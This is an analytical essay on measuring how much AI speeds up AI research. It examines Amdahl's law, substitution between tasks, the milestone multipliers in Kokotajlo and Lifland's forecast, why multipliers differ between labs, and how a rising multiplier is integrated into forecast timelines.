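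Neither side thought that overall progress had doubled. Greenblatt guessed that the serial labor acceleration in April was about 1.55, which gives a progress multiplier of 1.27 and an overall speedup of 1.18. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also says the fourfold uplift is very likely an overestimate. The elasticity matters more for predicting progress as AI improves. If Anthropic is right, its staff could become many times faster before overall progress doubled. If Greenblatt is right, it would double at a serial labor acceleration of about 5.

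### Amdahl's law

Even if compute were unlimited, AI might be unable to do some of the work. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the consequence. If a share u of a job stays at its old speed and the rest becomes s times as fast, then:

speedup of the whole job = 1 / (u + (1 − u)/s)

Suppose people still have to do a tenth of the research at their old speed. If the rest becomes 100 times as fast, the whole becomes 9.2 times as fast. If the rest takes no time, the whole becomes 10 times as fast, and better AI can raise that limit only by taking over some of the remaining tenth.

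*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* objects to the multipliers in Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast, which rise from 5 to 25, 250 and 2,000. For research to go 2,000 times faster, no more than a two-thousandth of the work could stay at its old speed. The essay points out that AI research includes many tasks besides running experiments, such as cleaning data, designing tests, managing training runs and checking safety, and that some will surely be harder to automate than others.

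Kokotajlo and Lifland anticipated the objection. They describe an AI that is superb at choosing experiments but can't help carry them out, in a company where carrying them out takes half of the researchers' time. Amdahl's law caps the gain from saving time on choosing at 2, but better choices also make each experiment more useful. If each experiment yields three times as much useful knowledge, research goes three times as fast even though no experiment finishes sooner. If the AI also chooses experiments instantly, the researchers have time for twice as many, and the gain is 6.

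The law is correct if the job stays the same. It gives the time needed to do the old list of tasks, which is why it also gives METR's figure of 1.7 for the engineer's old workload. But researchers want better algorithms, and they don't have to complete a fixed list of tasks to find them. If AI helps them find those algorithms with fewer experiments, the slow part of the work shrinks.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives a formula that covers the cases in between. Research consists of many tasks, AI can do some of them, and σ now measures how well more work on one task makes up for less work on another. If people have to do a share u of the tasks, the most that AI can multiply research labor is:

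ceiling = (1/u)^(1/(1 − σ))

When tasks can't substitute for each other at all, σ is zero, and leaving a tenth of tasks unautomated limits the gain in research labor to tenfold, as in Amdahl's law. At Tadepalli's baseline σ of 0.61, the limit is about 370-fold. Reaching that limit would take unlimited AI labor, but with AI labor worth 100 times the human staff, the gain is already about 68-fold at the baseline, compared with tenfold when there is no substitution. The baseline comes from a model of automation across the whole economy, and Tadepalli considers anything from 0 to 0.83 possible. These gains are in research labor alone, so scarce compute for experiments could still hold back progress.

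Anthropic's code output provides some evidence that researchers don't have to combine coding and other work in fixed proportions. Kwa assumes that they spent about half their time coding before AI. If each piece of other work needed a fixed amount of code, even instant coding could only double their code output, because they would have only twice as much time for everything else. Instead, they merged eight times as much code. Some of the increase is probably padding, since developers in an earlier METR experiment wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Correcting for that still leaves more than a fourfold increase. But if much of the additional code is for projects that barely matter, researchers' useful output could still be close to Amdahl's limit.

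Amdahl's law applies best when every advance needs a fixed amount of slow work that AI can't reduce. A company is close to this situation if AI writes all its code but people still choose the experiments, and better code doesn't help them choose. Kokotajlo and Lifland's superhuman coder does coding tasks at 30 times the speed of the company's best engineer, yet they give it a progress multiplier of only 5. Amdahl's law gives the same result if about a sixth of the work stays at its old speed.

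The law no longer limits research once AI can do all of the work. A commenter on the essay pointed out that the forecast's multiplier of 25 is for the superhuman AI researcher, which by definition does the best human researcher's whole job, faster and in many copies. People then no longer do a tenth of the work, so any remaining limit has to come from compute or slow experiments. The author agreed that the essay's objection had mostly rested on a misunderstanding of the forecast's milestones.

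Before full automation, choosing better experiments is the main way past the limit. The essay's author expects AI to gain this skill well after it can carry out experiments. In April 2026, the 18 people in another of Anthropic's internal surveys still named taste and verification among the major weaknesses of Claude Mythos Preview. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also cites a comparison by Anthropic in which the model made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. A win rate doesn't measure how much more researchers learn from each experiment, and a model could win most comparisons by small margins without making research much faster.

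## What does one number hide about speed, copies and quality?

Kokotajlo and Lifland assign their multipliers to four imagined AI systems. A multiplier combines how fast an AI works, how many copies the company can run and how good the AI is at research. Two AI workforces can therefore have the same multiplier for different reasons and may respond differently when conditions change.

### The four milestones

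| Milestone | What the AI can do | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding work of the company's best coder | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The whole job of the best human AI researcher | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, vastly better than the best human | 2,000 |

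At each milestone, the company can run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, and each agent finishes its tasks 30 times as fast as the best person. For the superhuman coder, the company must do this with 5% of its compute. The time a task takes doesn't include waiting for experiments. The requirements for speed and copies are the same at every milestone, so the rise in the progress multiplier from 25 to 2,000 comes entirely from better research.

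A company can give up some speed to run more copies of an AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland project that in 2027 OpenBrain could run 200,000 copies, each producing about 400 tokens (pieces of words) a second. They treat this as equivalent to 50,000 agents working at 30 times human speed. Fewer copies could run at up to 2,000 tokens a second on specialized chips.

"Vastly better" means that the superintelligent AI researcher is two jumps above the company's best researcher, where each jump is as large as the one from the company's median researcher to its best. If the best researcher's work is worth three times the median researcher's, the AI's work is worth nine times the best researcher's. The definition of superintelligence uses a similar standard for every cognitive task and compares the AI with the best professionals in each field.

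The same forecasters have since changed some of these definitions. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* calls the multiplier "AI R&D uplift" and replaces the superhuman coder with an "Automated Coder", which only has to do the work of the company's whole coding staff. It defines the superhuman AI researcher by research taste and no longer requires it to be 30 times faster. The old multiplier of 25 therefore doesn't apply to the new milestone of the same name.

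### How they reached 25

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the multiplier for a superhuman AI researcher in three ways. The most detailed method starts with the company's existing staff and changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Factor | Running total | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone works 30 times as fast | 7 | 7 | Poll of 6 people, adjusted |
| There are 30 times as many workers | 3 | 21 | Their own estimate |
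| Everyone is as good as the best researcher | 2.5 | 52 | Survey of 8 people |
| The workers are mostly copies of each other | about 0.5 | 26 | A guess |

**Speed.** If everyone works 30 times as fast with the same chips, each hour of their work gets only a thirtieth of the compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore needed to estimate how much scarce compute slows research. In an informal Slack poll, six AI safety researchers estimated how fast they would progress with a tenth of their compute. The median was 60% of their current speed, and the answers ranged from 20% to 100%. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% because they thought researchers at leading AI companies depend more on compute. They then estimated that a thirtieth of the compute would leave 22% of the speed, so working 30 times as fast would make research progress about 7 times as fast (30 × 0.22 = 6.6).

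The 22% seems to be an arithmetic error. The footnote gives the formula 0.4^(log 30 / log 10), a power law in which every tenfold cut in compute slows research by the same proportion. The formula works out to about 26%, which makes the factor 7.7 and the final multiplier about 29.

However, the poll answers don't fit a power law. The same six people thought that ten times their current compute would make them only 1.18 times as fast. If a tenfold cut in compute leaves them 60% as fast, then under a power law a tenfold increase would make them 1.67 times as fast. Compute seems to matter more the scarcer it gets, so 22% could be closer to the truth than 26%.

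Either way, the slip matters much less than the choice of survey answer. With the poll's median answer of 60%, the factor for speed would be 14, and with its lowest answer it would be less than 3. A larger Twitter poll, with 185 responses, asked only about having ten times more compute. About a quarter of respondents expected a gain of less than 20%, while more than a third expected to go more than twice as fast. The two forecasters also disagree about whether to adjust the factor because AIs don't sleep. Lifland would raise it from 7 to about 10, while Kokotajlo would leave it at 7.

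**Copies.** Thirty times as many workers multiply the rate of progress by only 3, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6. The extra workers could watch experiments and stop them early, check each design more carefully, and pursue research that needs little compute, such as theory. But they also slow each other down. One of the five researchers Forethought interviewed warned that they might "just create more work for each other", such as reviewing each other's code.

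A rough calculation supports the figure of 3. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, multiplying the number of coders helps about as much as multiplying their speed by the square root of that number. By this rule, having 30 times as many workers helps about as much as making them work 5.5 times as fast. Under the power law above, progress grows as speed to the power of 0.6, so the additional workers make progress about 2.8 times as fast.

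The same arithmetic shows why total labor is a poor guide to progress. Thirty times as many workers at 30 times the speed is 900 times as much labor, which gives a progress factor of about 21 under these formulas. The same amount of labor would give a factor of about 8 if it came from 900 times as many workers at ordinary speed, and about 59 if it came from the existing staff working 900 times as fast. The last figure extrapolates the power law far beyond the evidence, but the ranking of the three cases is probably right.

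**Quality.** Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person instead of the median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, while Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4. Because a real company already has some excellent people, they assumed that it was halfway there in ratio terms and took the square root, which leaves a speedup of 2.5 times.

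**Diversity.** A company staffed by copies of one AI might have blind spots that a mixed group of people would catch. Kokotajlo and Lifland "wildly guess" that this multiplies the pace by 0.28 to 0.95, a loss of about half at the middle of the range. They already require the superhuman AI researcher to match top researchers with different specialties, so the deduction is for weaknesses the copies share.

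Their 90% interval for the whole calculation runs from 8 to 139.

### How much better research can get

The multipliers of 250 and 2,000 depend even more heavily on the survey of eight people. When Kokotajlo and Lifland asked only about research taste, leaving out engineering skill, the median estimate of the gap between a company of median researchers and a company of the best researchers was 3.25 times. Two such jumps make a factor of about 10, which takes the multiplier from 25 to 250. For superintelligence, they multiplied 250 by 8 to get 2,000. If the true gap were 2, the superintelligent AI researcher's multiplier would be 100, and a gap of 4 would make it 400.

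Researchers disagree about how much improving research taste could help. One Forethought interviewee thought that choosing experiments almost perfectly "isn't that much better than what competent researchers already do." Another argued that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, so an AI that could pick them out would learn much more. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the best possible taste could make research at least 1,000 times as fast as top human taste does, mainly because they see no sign of returns falling off among the best human researchers. This extrapolates far beyond the human range, though later estimates have supported the gap within that range. In a 2026 forecast update, the three forecasters at the AI Futures Project put the ratio between top and median taste at 4 to 4.35. Lifland raised an earlier estimate of 3.7 after seeing early results from a test of research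 taste.

*TasteVal* (2026) measures taste directly by separating the design and interpretation of experiments from the coding. It compared 20 models with 24 human researchers on eight research tasks. With a budget of 40 GPU-hours, the best model, Opus 5.5, did better than the human experts. The models' taste, measured as a compute multiplier, had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The tasks were small and easy to check, and the models didn't choose which problems to work on.

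A compute multiplier can be larger than the progress multiplier it produces. *TastyBench* also describes taste as multiplying the efficiency of compute, because researchers who pick the right experiments learn more from the same chips. But if research goes 40% as fast with a tenth of the compute, then by the same power law it goes only 2.5 times as fast with ten times the compute. An AI whose taste saved nine tenths of the compute would therefore have a progress multiplier of 2.5 from that saving alone. The multiplier would reach 10 only if better choices also saved nine tenths of the labor.

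### Why multiplying speedups gives too much

Kokotajlo and Lifland also estimated the multiplier for the superhuman coder by listing the ways that AI could speed up research, estimating each one, and multiplying them. Their largest factor, 1.5 to 3, was for switching resources between projects more freely. Today, if a team had all of the company's compute instead of a fifth of it, it might go only 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would stand idle while people wrote code. With almost instant coding, the team could go about five times as fast, so it would make sense to concentrate on the most important project. They added factors for smaller experiments, less wasted compute and more elaborate experiments, then made a small deduction for lack of diversity. The product was 5.8, and they settled on 5.

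For the superhuman AI researcher, they multiplied that result by seven more factors and got 417, with a 90% interval from 130 to 1,900. They thought this was too high and gave more weight to their other methods.

Part of the problem is Amdahl's law. Most of the separate speedups that Forethought's interviewees estimated were for the experimental part of a project. If experiments take half of a project's time, two improvements that each double the speed of experiments make them 4 times as fast together, but the whole project only 1.6 times as fast.

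Multiplying speedups can also count the same waste twice. Suppose bugs ruin 50 of every 100 experiments, and 50 of the 100 weren't worth running. Fixing the bugs would double the number of experiments that run correctly, and choosing experiments better would double the number worth running, so multiplying the two gives a speedup of 4. But if 40 experiments had both problems, then 60 had at least one and the other 40 were already useful, so fixing everything would produce only 2.5 times as many useful results.

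Errors multiply as well. If each of the seven additional factors were 50% too high, the product would be 17 times too high, enough to turn 25 into 417.

In the interviews, one researcher expected research to go about 20 times as fast overall, but gave separate speedups that multiply to between 400 and 20,000. Another expected three years of progress to take one year, a speedup of 3, but gave separate speedups that multiply to only about 1.5. Across all five interviews, Kokotajlo and Lifland calculated an average of 14 from the separate speedups and 5 from the direct answers.

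The superhuman coder's 5 may be too high for the same reasons. Reducing its 5.8 by the same proportion on a logarithmic scale as is needed to bring 417 down to 25 would give about 2.6. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that the implausible 417 counts against their figure for the coder, but they also left out any help the coder would give with choosing experiments.

### Do the surveys agree?

For their remaining method, Kokotajlo and Lifland started from the interviewees' direct answers. They doubled the typical overall speedup of 5 to get a figure for algorithms, then multiplied by 2.5 because the superhuman AI researcher is as good as the best person. This gave 24, with a 90% interval from 5 to 112. They were surprised that this was so close to the 26 from the step-by-step method, and they chose 25.

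The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Both methods use the same factor of 2.5, from the same eight people. Only the step-by-step method deducts for lost diversity, even though the interviewees had imagined copies of every employee, a much more varied workforce than copies of one AI. If both methods made this deduction, the interview method would give about 12 and the step-by-step method 26. If neither did, they would give 24 and 52. Either way, they differ by about a factor of two, which is still fairly close for questions this hard but doesn't justify much confidence in 25.

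### Three workforces with a multiplier of 3

Even a perfectly accurate multiplier would leave out where the speedup comes from. Suppose three companies each have a multiplier of 3:

- The fast company's AI makes its existing staff work 22 times as fast.
- The numerous company's AI gives it 500 times as many workers, at human speed.
- The gifted company has the same number of workers at the same speed, but its AI chooses experiments that yield three times as much.

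These figures come from the CES function with ρ at −0.4, and from the rule that more workers help as much as the square root of that increase in speed. Here is how the multipliers might change under different conditions:

| Workforce | Usual conditions | Twice the experiment compute | Long waits | Few good ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 3 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 3 |
| Numerous | 3 | 3.7 | 1.7 | 2 |
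| Gifted | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.9 |

Doubling experiment compute would make researchers without AI about 1.4 times as fast. The gifted company would speed up in the same proportion, so its multiplier would stay at 3. The fast and numerous companies have far more labor than their compute can support, so they would become about 1.7 times as fast, and their multiplier would rise to 3.7 even though their AI is no better. Halving their compute instead would lower their multiplier to 2.5. The size of this effect depends on how well labor can replace compute. Under the Cobb–Douglas formula, all three companies' multipliers would stay at 3.

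**Long waits.** Suppose people would need 60 weeks to reach a goal: three rounds, each with ten weeks of work followed by a ten-week training run that nobody can shorten. The fast company does each round's work in half a week but still waits for the run, so it needs 31.5 weeks. Suppose the numerous company can divide eight weeks of each round's work among its workers, but the other two weeks are decisions that must be made in order. It needs at least 36 weeks. The gifted company takes the full 20 weeks for a round but learns as much from it as people would from three, so it finishes first.

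Better taste wouldn't help a company finish one particular run sooner, such as the final training of a new model. The gifted company would take as long as people would, while the fast company would start the run sooner.

*Pseudocode for the model* describes a simulation of AI research that Lifland wrote in early 2024. A team with ordinary taste picks an experiment at random from a pool of 10,000 possible ones, while a team with a taste of 4 draws four and runs the best. AI can speed up design, coding and analysis, but it can shorten an experiment's running time only by monitoring the run better.

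Suppose one experiment in five is worth running. A random choice is worth running 20% of the time, and the best of four is worth running 59% of the time, so the gifted company learns about three times as much. If only one in 50 is worth running, the figures are 2% and 7.8%, and the gifted company learns 3.9 times as much. The fast company still tests three times as many ideas as people would, so its multiplier stays at 3. The numerous company may do worse, because copies of the same AI tend to have the same ideas. If a third of its experiments repeat what other copies are already testing, its multiplier falls to 2.

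The gifted company's advantage would disappear if the pool were nearly empty, because this kind of taste only helps a team choose among existing ideas. To keep making progress, the AI would have to think of new ones. The models in *TasteVal* haven't shown much of this ability, and made their gains mostly by modestly optimizing known methods.

### What to report with the multiplier

A company that publishes a multiplier should also report how much faster its AI does the work, how many copies it runs, and how much more it learns from each experiment. It should say whose speed the AI is compared with, because an AI that is 30 times as fast as the company's best coder is a good deal more useful than one that is 30 times as fast as an average one. It should also report the share of compute needed to run the copies, since those chips can't run experiments at the same time. It would also help to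 know whether the copies come from one model or several.

The company should also describe the conditions under which it measured the multiplier, especially its supply of experiment compute and the usual length of its experiments. The fast company might usefully report "a multiplier of 3 from staff who work 22 times as fast, choose experiments no better than before, and run experiments that last a few days." A reader could tell from this that more chips would help the company a lot and that longer training runs would slow it down.

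The AI Futures Project already estimates coding speed and research taste separately. Taste is harder to judge from ordinary company records than coding speed, because lines of code and completed tasks don't show how much researchers learned. Tests such as *TasteVal* could provide some of the missing evidence if they also covered larger experiments and the choice of research problems.

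## Why does the same model give different multipliers in different places?

A multiplier depends on the lab as well as the model. It varies with how much compute the lab has, who works there, what they study, which tools they use with the model, and how long they have had to get used to it. If a company announces that its new model has a multiplier of 3, another company using the same model would probably get a different number, and the first company might get a different one six months later.

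### One model in three labs

Imagine three labs that use the same model. Lab A gets a serial labor acceleration of 4, and its labor exponent, which sets how strongly progress depends on labor, is 0.55. Lab B gets the same acceleration, but its research depends more on compute, so its exponent is only 0.3. Lab C does the same kind of research as Lab A but can't afford to run as much AI, so its acceleration is only 2. Raising each lab's acceleration to the power of its exponent gives its multiplier:

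| Lab | Serial labor acceleration | Labor exponent | Multiplier | Multiplier if the acceleration doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.55 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| B | 4 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| C | 2 | 0.55 | 1.5 | 2.1 |

Both exponents are within the range that Greenblatt of Redwood Research finds plausible, but two real labs might differ by less than Labs A and B do.

Labs B and C have almost the same multiplier, but they would need different things to catch up with Lab A. Lab C could catch up by running more copies of the model it already has. Lab B's staff would have to become about 13 times as fast as they are without AI, which probably requires a much better model. Under this formula, more chips for experiments wouldn't raise Lab B's multiplier, because they would speed up its human-only baseline just as much.

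If Lab C can't buy more chips, it has to take them from its experiments. If it moves a tenth of its experiment compute to running the AI and this raises its acceleration to 4, its multiplier rises from 1.5 to about 2.0. That is slightly less than Lab A's because the human-only baseline would still use those chips for experiments. If the same acceleration takes half of its experiment compute, the multiplier is only 1.6. If it takes more than about 57%, Lab C would do better to keep using the chips for experiments.

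Outsiders usually can't see how a company divides its chips. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public track three things: compute allocation, how much AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee it.

More productive researchers have more ideas to test, which gives their lab a reason to buy more experiment compute. If Lab A quadrupled its experiment compute to match its staff's new speed, its research would go four times as fast as before it had the AI, although the multiplier would still be 2.1. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that something like this happened at Anthropic. Tadepalli estimates that accounting for the added compute reduces AI's share of the company's acceleration from METR's estimate of 80% to less than half.

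### What the researchers study

A lab's dependence on compute comes partly from its research topics. One researcher who answered Kokotajlo and Lifland's Slack poll said that with a tenth of the compute, empirical research would go half as fast and theory wouldn't slow down at all. If the exponents for labor and compute add up to one, as in Greenblatt's formula, these answers imply a labor exponent of about 0.7 for empirical research and 1 for theory. The same fourfold acceleration would then make empirical research 2.6 times as fast and theory four times as fast. This is one person's guess, but it shows how two teams in the same lab could get different multipliers from the same model.

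The acceleration itself also varies with the kind of work. Greenblatt guessed a multiplier of 1.55 for all of the Anthropic staff's work and about 1.75 for research engineering alone. A company that asked only its engineers would therefore overestimate how much AI speeds up its staff's work overall.

### Staff and tools

The same amount of AI labor helps a small lab more than a large one. Suppose a lab can run AI agents that do the work of 100 additional researchers. They triple the workforce of a lab with 50 people but add only a tenth to a lab with 1,000. If multiplying the workforce by some factor helps as much as multiplying each worker's speed by the square root of that factor, and the labor exponent is 0.55, the small lab's multiplier is 1.35 and the large lab's is 1.03. The large lab would need 20 times as many agents to match the small lab's multiplier.

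The effect of researchers' skill is harder to predict. An AI that chooses experiments as well as an average researcher would help a lab of beginners a lot and might not help a lab of experts at all. But experts may be better at giving the AI useful work and noticing its mistakes. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI tools could widen the gap between researchers who use them well and those who don't. They also warn that results from trials comparing people with and without AI will depend on the participants' expertise, so anyone who runs such a trial should report it.

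Most labs surround a model with software, often called a scaffold or harness, that lets it run programs, keep notes and work through long tasks. Chan and colleagues point out that benchmark results can depend on this software, which makes results from different setups hard to compare. The same is probably true of multipliers.

Large numbers of agents also need what Epoch AI calls "parallelization technology", meaning tools for dividing up their work and combining the results. Epoch AI proposes that the usable research effort is the smaller of the effort available and the effort these tools can handle. Suppose two labs each run 1,000 agents, but one lab's tools can coordinate all of them and the other's can coordinate only 50. Under this rule, the second lab gains nothing from its other 950 agents.

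### Why the multiplier changes when the model doesn't

People need time to learn what a new model can do. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, an early version became available inside the company on February 24, six weeks before the card came out, so the staff who estimated that the model made them four times as productive had used it for no longer than that. They might have become more productive later as they learned to use it, or they might have given it the tasks it was best at and overestimated how much it would help with the rest.

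*My picture of the present in AI*, an essay written before the Mythos announcement, estimates that AI made research engineering about 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026 and about 1.6 times as fast a few months later at OpenAI and Anthropic. It attributes the increase to better models, better tools, new ways of working, and people moving to work where AI helps more, so some of the increase would probably have happened with the same models.

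Moving to work that suits AI can make a lab's multiplier look higher than it is. Suppose a lab drops a promising project because AI can't help with it and takes up another that AI makes five times as fast. The lab's multiplier is 5 only if its researchers, working without AI, would have made equally valuable progress on either project. If their progress on the first would have been twice as valuable, the multiplier is 2.5.

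A multiplier can also fall because the AI uses up the improvements it is able to find. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare research to picking apples from a tree. People can eventually reach every apple, while the AI picks quickly but can reach only the lower ones. The share of apples left on the tree is:

apples left = λ × e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H·x_H)

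Here λ (lambda) is the share that the AI can reach at the start, x_H and x_A are the spending on people and on AI, and r_H and r_A are how fast each finds apples for a given amount of spending. The first term is the low apples, which both people and AI pick, and the second is the high ones, which only people pick. If spending on both stays constant, the multiplier at any moment follows from the formula:

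multiplier = 1 + (AI's picking speed ÷ people's picking speed) × (share of the remaining apples that AI can reach)

Suppose people find 2% of the remaining improvements each week. At the start, the AI is able to find 40% of the improvements, and it finds those ten times as fast as people do.

| Weeks of using the AI | Share of remaining improvements within its reach | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 5 |
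| 10 | 8% | 1.8 |
| 20 | 1% | 1.1 |

After 20 weeks, the AI is as capable as it was at the start and the lab keeps everything the AI found, but the lab now makes progress only slightly faster than people would alone. A rival that started using the same AI in week 20 would have a multiplier of 5 but worse algorithms. A new model that could reach 60% of the original improvements would raise the first lab's multiplier back to about 4.4.

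The multiplier still falls under Kokotajlo and Lifland's definition, even though it compares people with and without AI on the same problems, because in this model the remaining problems become harder for AI than for people.

AI may also be able to find a larger share of the possible improvements in some fields than in others. Cunningham and Shetty expect AI agents to find fewer improvements in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model, because testing whether a change works at full scale takes a lot of time and compute. They expect agents to do better at getting more out of a finished model, for instance with better prompts or a better harness, because these ideas take little time and compute to test. If the AI could reach 10% of the improvements in pre-training and 60% of those in prompts and harnesses, its initial multipliers under the same assumptions would be 2 for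 pre-training and 7 for prompts and harnesses.

Some evidence from early 2026 fits the idea that AI mostly found easier improvements. Cunningham and Shetty describe a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which the time has fallen from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. Two of AI's changes saved about 1% each, while Muon, a training method that people invented, saved 21%. Separately, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent work on similar code for about two days. It tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, for a combined improvement of roughly 11%.

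These examples show what the AI of that time could find, but they don't show that the multiplier at a whole company fell afterwards. Cunningham and Shetty expect overall progress to look smooth, because companies release new models often and each human discovery gives AI more to work on. The apple-picking model leaves out the help AI gives people with their own research. The fall is more likely to matter on a narrow problem, such as making one program run faster, than across everything a company does.

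### The standard company in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and Lifland handle differences between labs by calculating every multiplier with OpenBrain's projected staff and compute. If OpenBrain resembled Lab A, the model in the three-lab example would have a multiplier of 2.1 no matter which lab owned it. They also give any new hires time to adapt to the company and its AI, which removes some of the effect of inexperience.

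This is similar to rating cars' fuel economy on a standard route. Few drivers get exactly the official figure, but buyers can compare cars without worrying about who drove them. However, nobody can test a model at OpenBrain, so a forecaster has to measure it in a real lab and then estimate how the result would change with OpenBrain's staff and compute. That estimate requires knowing the exponents and the other facts that made the labs differ.

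Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that the standard figure may not fit any actual lab. If Lab B's managers planned with the standard 2.1, they would expect research that would take a year without AI to take under six months, but it would take them about eight.

Even under this convention, the same model could have different multipliers. Kokotajlo and Lifland don't specify which tools OpenBrain would use with another company's model, and a good harness could change the result. A standard multiplier also needs a date, because OpenBrain's projected staff and compute grow from year to year, so a model's multiplier could be different for the OpenBrain of 2028 than for the OpenBrain of 2027.

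### Can multipliers still rank models?

Multipliers can still put models in roughly the right order if the same lab uses both models under the same conditions, and the better one helps at least as much with every part of the research. For example, a model that made staff four times as fast would have a higher multiplier than one that made them three times as fast at both Lab A (2.1 versus 1.8) and Lab B (1.5 versus 1.4).

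Two labs can rank the same models differently if the models have different strengths. Suppose the first model makes staff four times as fast, while the second makes them twice as fast but also chooses experiments so well that each advance takes half the compute. The second model has a multiplier of 2 at both labs. The first has a multiplier of 2.1 at Lab A and 1.5 at Lab B, so Lab A would slightly prefer the first model and Lab B should choose the second. The compute needed to run each model can also change the ranking, because a lab with few chips may get more from a model it can run all day than from a better one it has to ration.

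Comparing figures from different labs is even riskier. The model that makes staff three times as fast has a multiplier of 1.8 at Lab A, while the better model has a multiplier of only 1.5 at Lab B. For the same reason, we can't rank Anthropic's and Google's models from reports of each company's progress. METR found that Anthropic's pace has doubled. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that DeepMind's chief calls AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's progress.

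Even a large gap between two labs' multipliers doesn't reliably show which lab has the more powerful AI, because differences between labs grow as AI becomes more powerful. At an acceleration of 4, Lab A's multiplier is 1.4 times Lab B's. By Greenblatt's formula, Lab A would need an acceleration of about 350 to reach a multiplier of 25, Kokotajlo and Lifland's figure for the superhuman AI researcher. The same acceleration would give Lab B a multiplier of only 5.8, just above the 5 they give for the superhuman coder. Greenblatt doesn't trust the formula for increases this large, and the true gap could be wider if scarce compute caps Lab B's progress.

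## How is a changing multiplier added up over time?

In Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast, each better AI speeds up the work on the next one, so the multiplier keeps rising. Dividing the years humans would need without AI by a single multiplier therefore gives the wrong duration. A forecaster has to add up the progress made at each multiplier.

Over a period short enough that the multiplier hardly changes, the human-only years gained are the multiplier times the calendar time. A company that spends three months at a multiplier of 2, three months at 4 and six months at 6 gains 0.5 + 1 + 3 = 4.5 human-only years in one year. If the multiplier changes continuously, the sum becomes an integral:

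human-only years gained = ∫ m(t) dt

Here m(t) is the multiplier at time t, and the integral is the area under the graph of m(t) against calendar time.

### Averaging over time and over distance

If a company spends half a year at a multiplier of 1 and half a year at 3, it makes as much progress in that year as humans alone would make in 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 years. Its average multiplier for the year is therefore 2.

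Now suppose the company has two human-only years of research to do, and does half of it at a multiplier of 1 and the other half at 3. The slow half takes a year and the fast half takes four months, so the company finishes in 16 months. Its average multiplier is only 1.5, because it spends three quarters of its time on the slow half.

Forecasters usually know how much progress the next milestone requires but not how long it will take, so they underestimate the wait if they use a plain average of the multipliers. Kokotajlo and Lifland put the superhuman AI researcher four human-only years beyond the superhuman coder, and their multiplier rises from 5 to 25 between the two. The plain average is 15, which would make the wait a little over three months. Under their own assumption about how the multiplier rises, the average is about 10 and the wait is nearly five months.

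### A formula for a rising multiplier

That assumption is that the multiplier rises exponentially with progress, meaning that equal amounts of research multiply it by equal factors. If the multiplier goes from a to b over a gap of H human-only years, then after a fraction x of the research it is:

m(x) = a × (b/a)^x

Halfway from 5 to 25, for example, the multiplier is 11.2. A small step dx contains H·dx human-only years of research, which take H·dx/m(x) years of calendar time. Adding up all the steps from x = 0 to x = 1 gives the calendar time T:

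T = H(b − a) / (a·b·ln(b/a))

Kokotajlo and Lifland got their results from a simulation instead, but the formula comes close to its medians:

| Gap | Human-only years | Multiplier | Years by the formula | Years in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 | 5 to 25 | 0.40 | 0.3 |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
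| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The small difference in the first row arises because the 4 years apply only if there is a gap. There is a 15% chance of no gap, because the first superhuman coder might already be a superhuman AI researcher. Counting those cases as zero lowers the median gap to about 3.4 human-only years, which take 0.34 calendar years.

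The three gaps add up to a little over ten months under the formula. In the scenario they take nine months, from March to December 2027, while the forecast's median date for superintelligence is April 2028. The forecast's date is later than the formula implies because some simulated gaps are extremely long, and when ranges are this lopsided, the median of a sum can be well above the sum of the medians. The scenario's dates weren't taken directly from the forecast. Lifland told AXRP that the forecast informed the relative placement of the milestones but mainly explained the forecasters' reasoning, since changing the pace of the story would have meant a lot of rewriting.

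### Other ways to fill in the middle

A forecaster who has settled on the two multipliers and the distance between them still has to choose a path from one to the other. For the first gap, with 4 human-only years and multipliers of 5 and 25, the choice matters a good deal:

| How the multiplier gets from 5 to 25 | Calendar years |
|---|---|
| It stays at 5 until the end of the gap | 0.80 |
| It rises exponentially with progress | 0.40 |
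| It rises exponentially with calendar time | 0.32 |
| It rises by the same amount every day | 0.27 |
| It jumps to 25 at the start | 0.16 |

If the multiplier rises exponentially with calendar time, the time taken is T = H·ln(b/a)/(b − a). Research finishes sooner in this case because the multiplier reaches 11.2 after 31% of the research instead of half. The total for all three gaps falls from ten months to seven and a half.

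Kokotajlo and Lifland's result for the last gap, 0.16 years, matches a multiplier that rises with progress, although they describe it as interpolated "over time". If it rose with calendar time, the result would be 0.11 years. Progress is also the more sensible choice, because a company's research speeds up when its AI gets better, not just because time passes.

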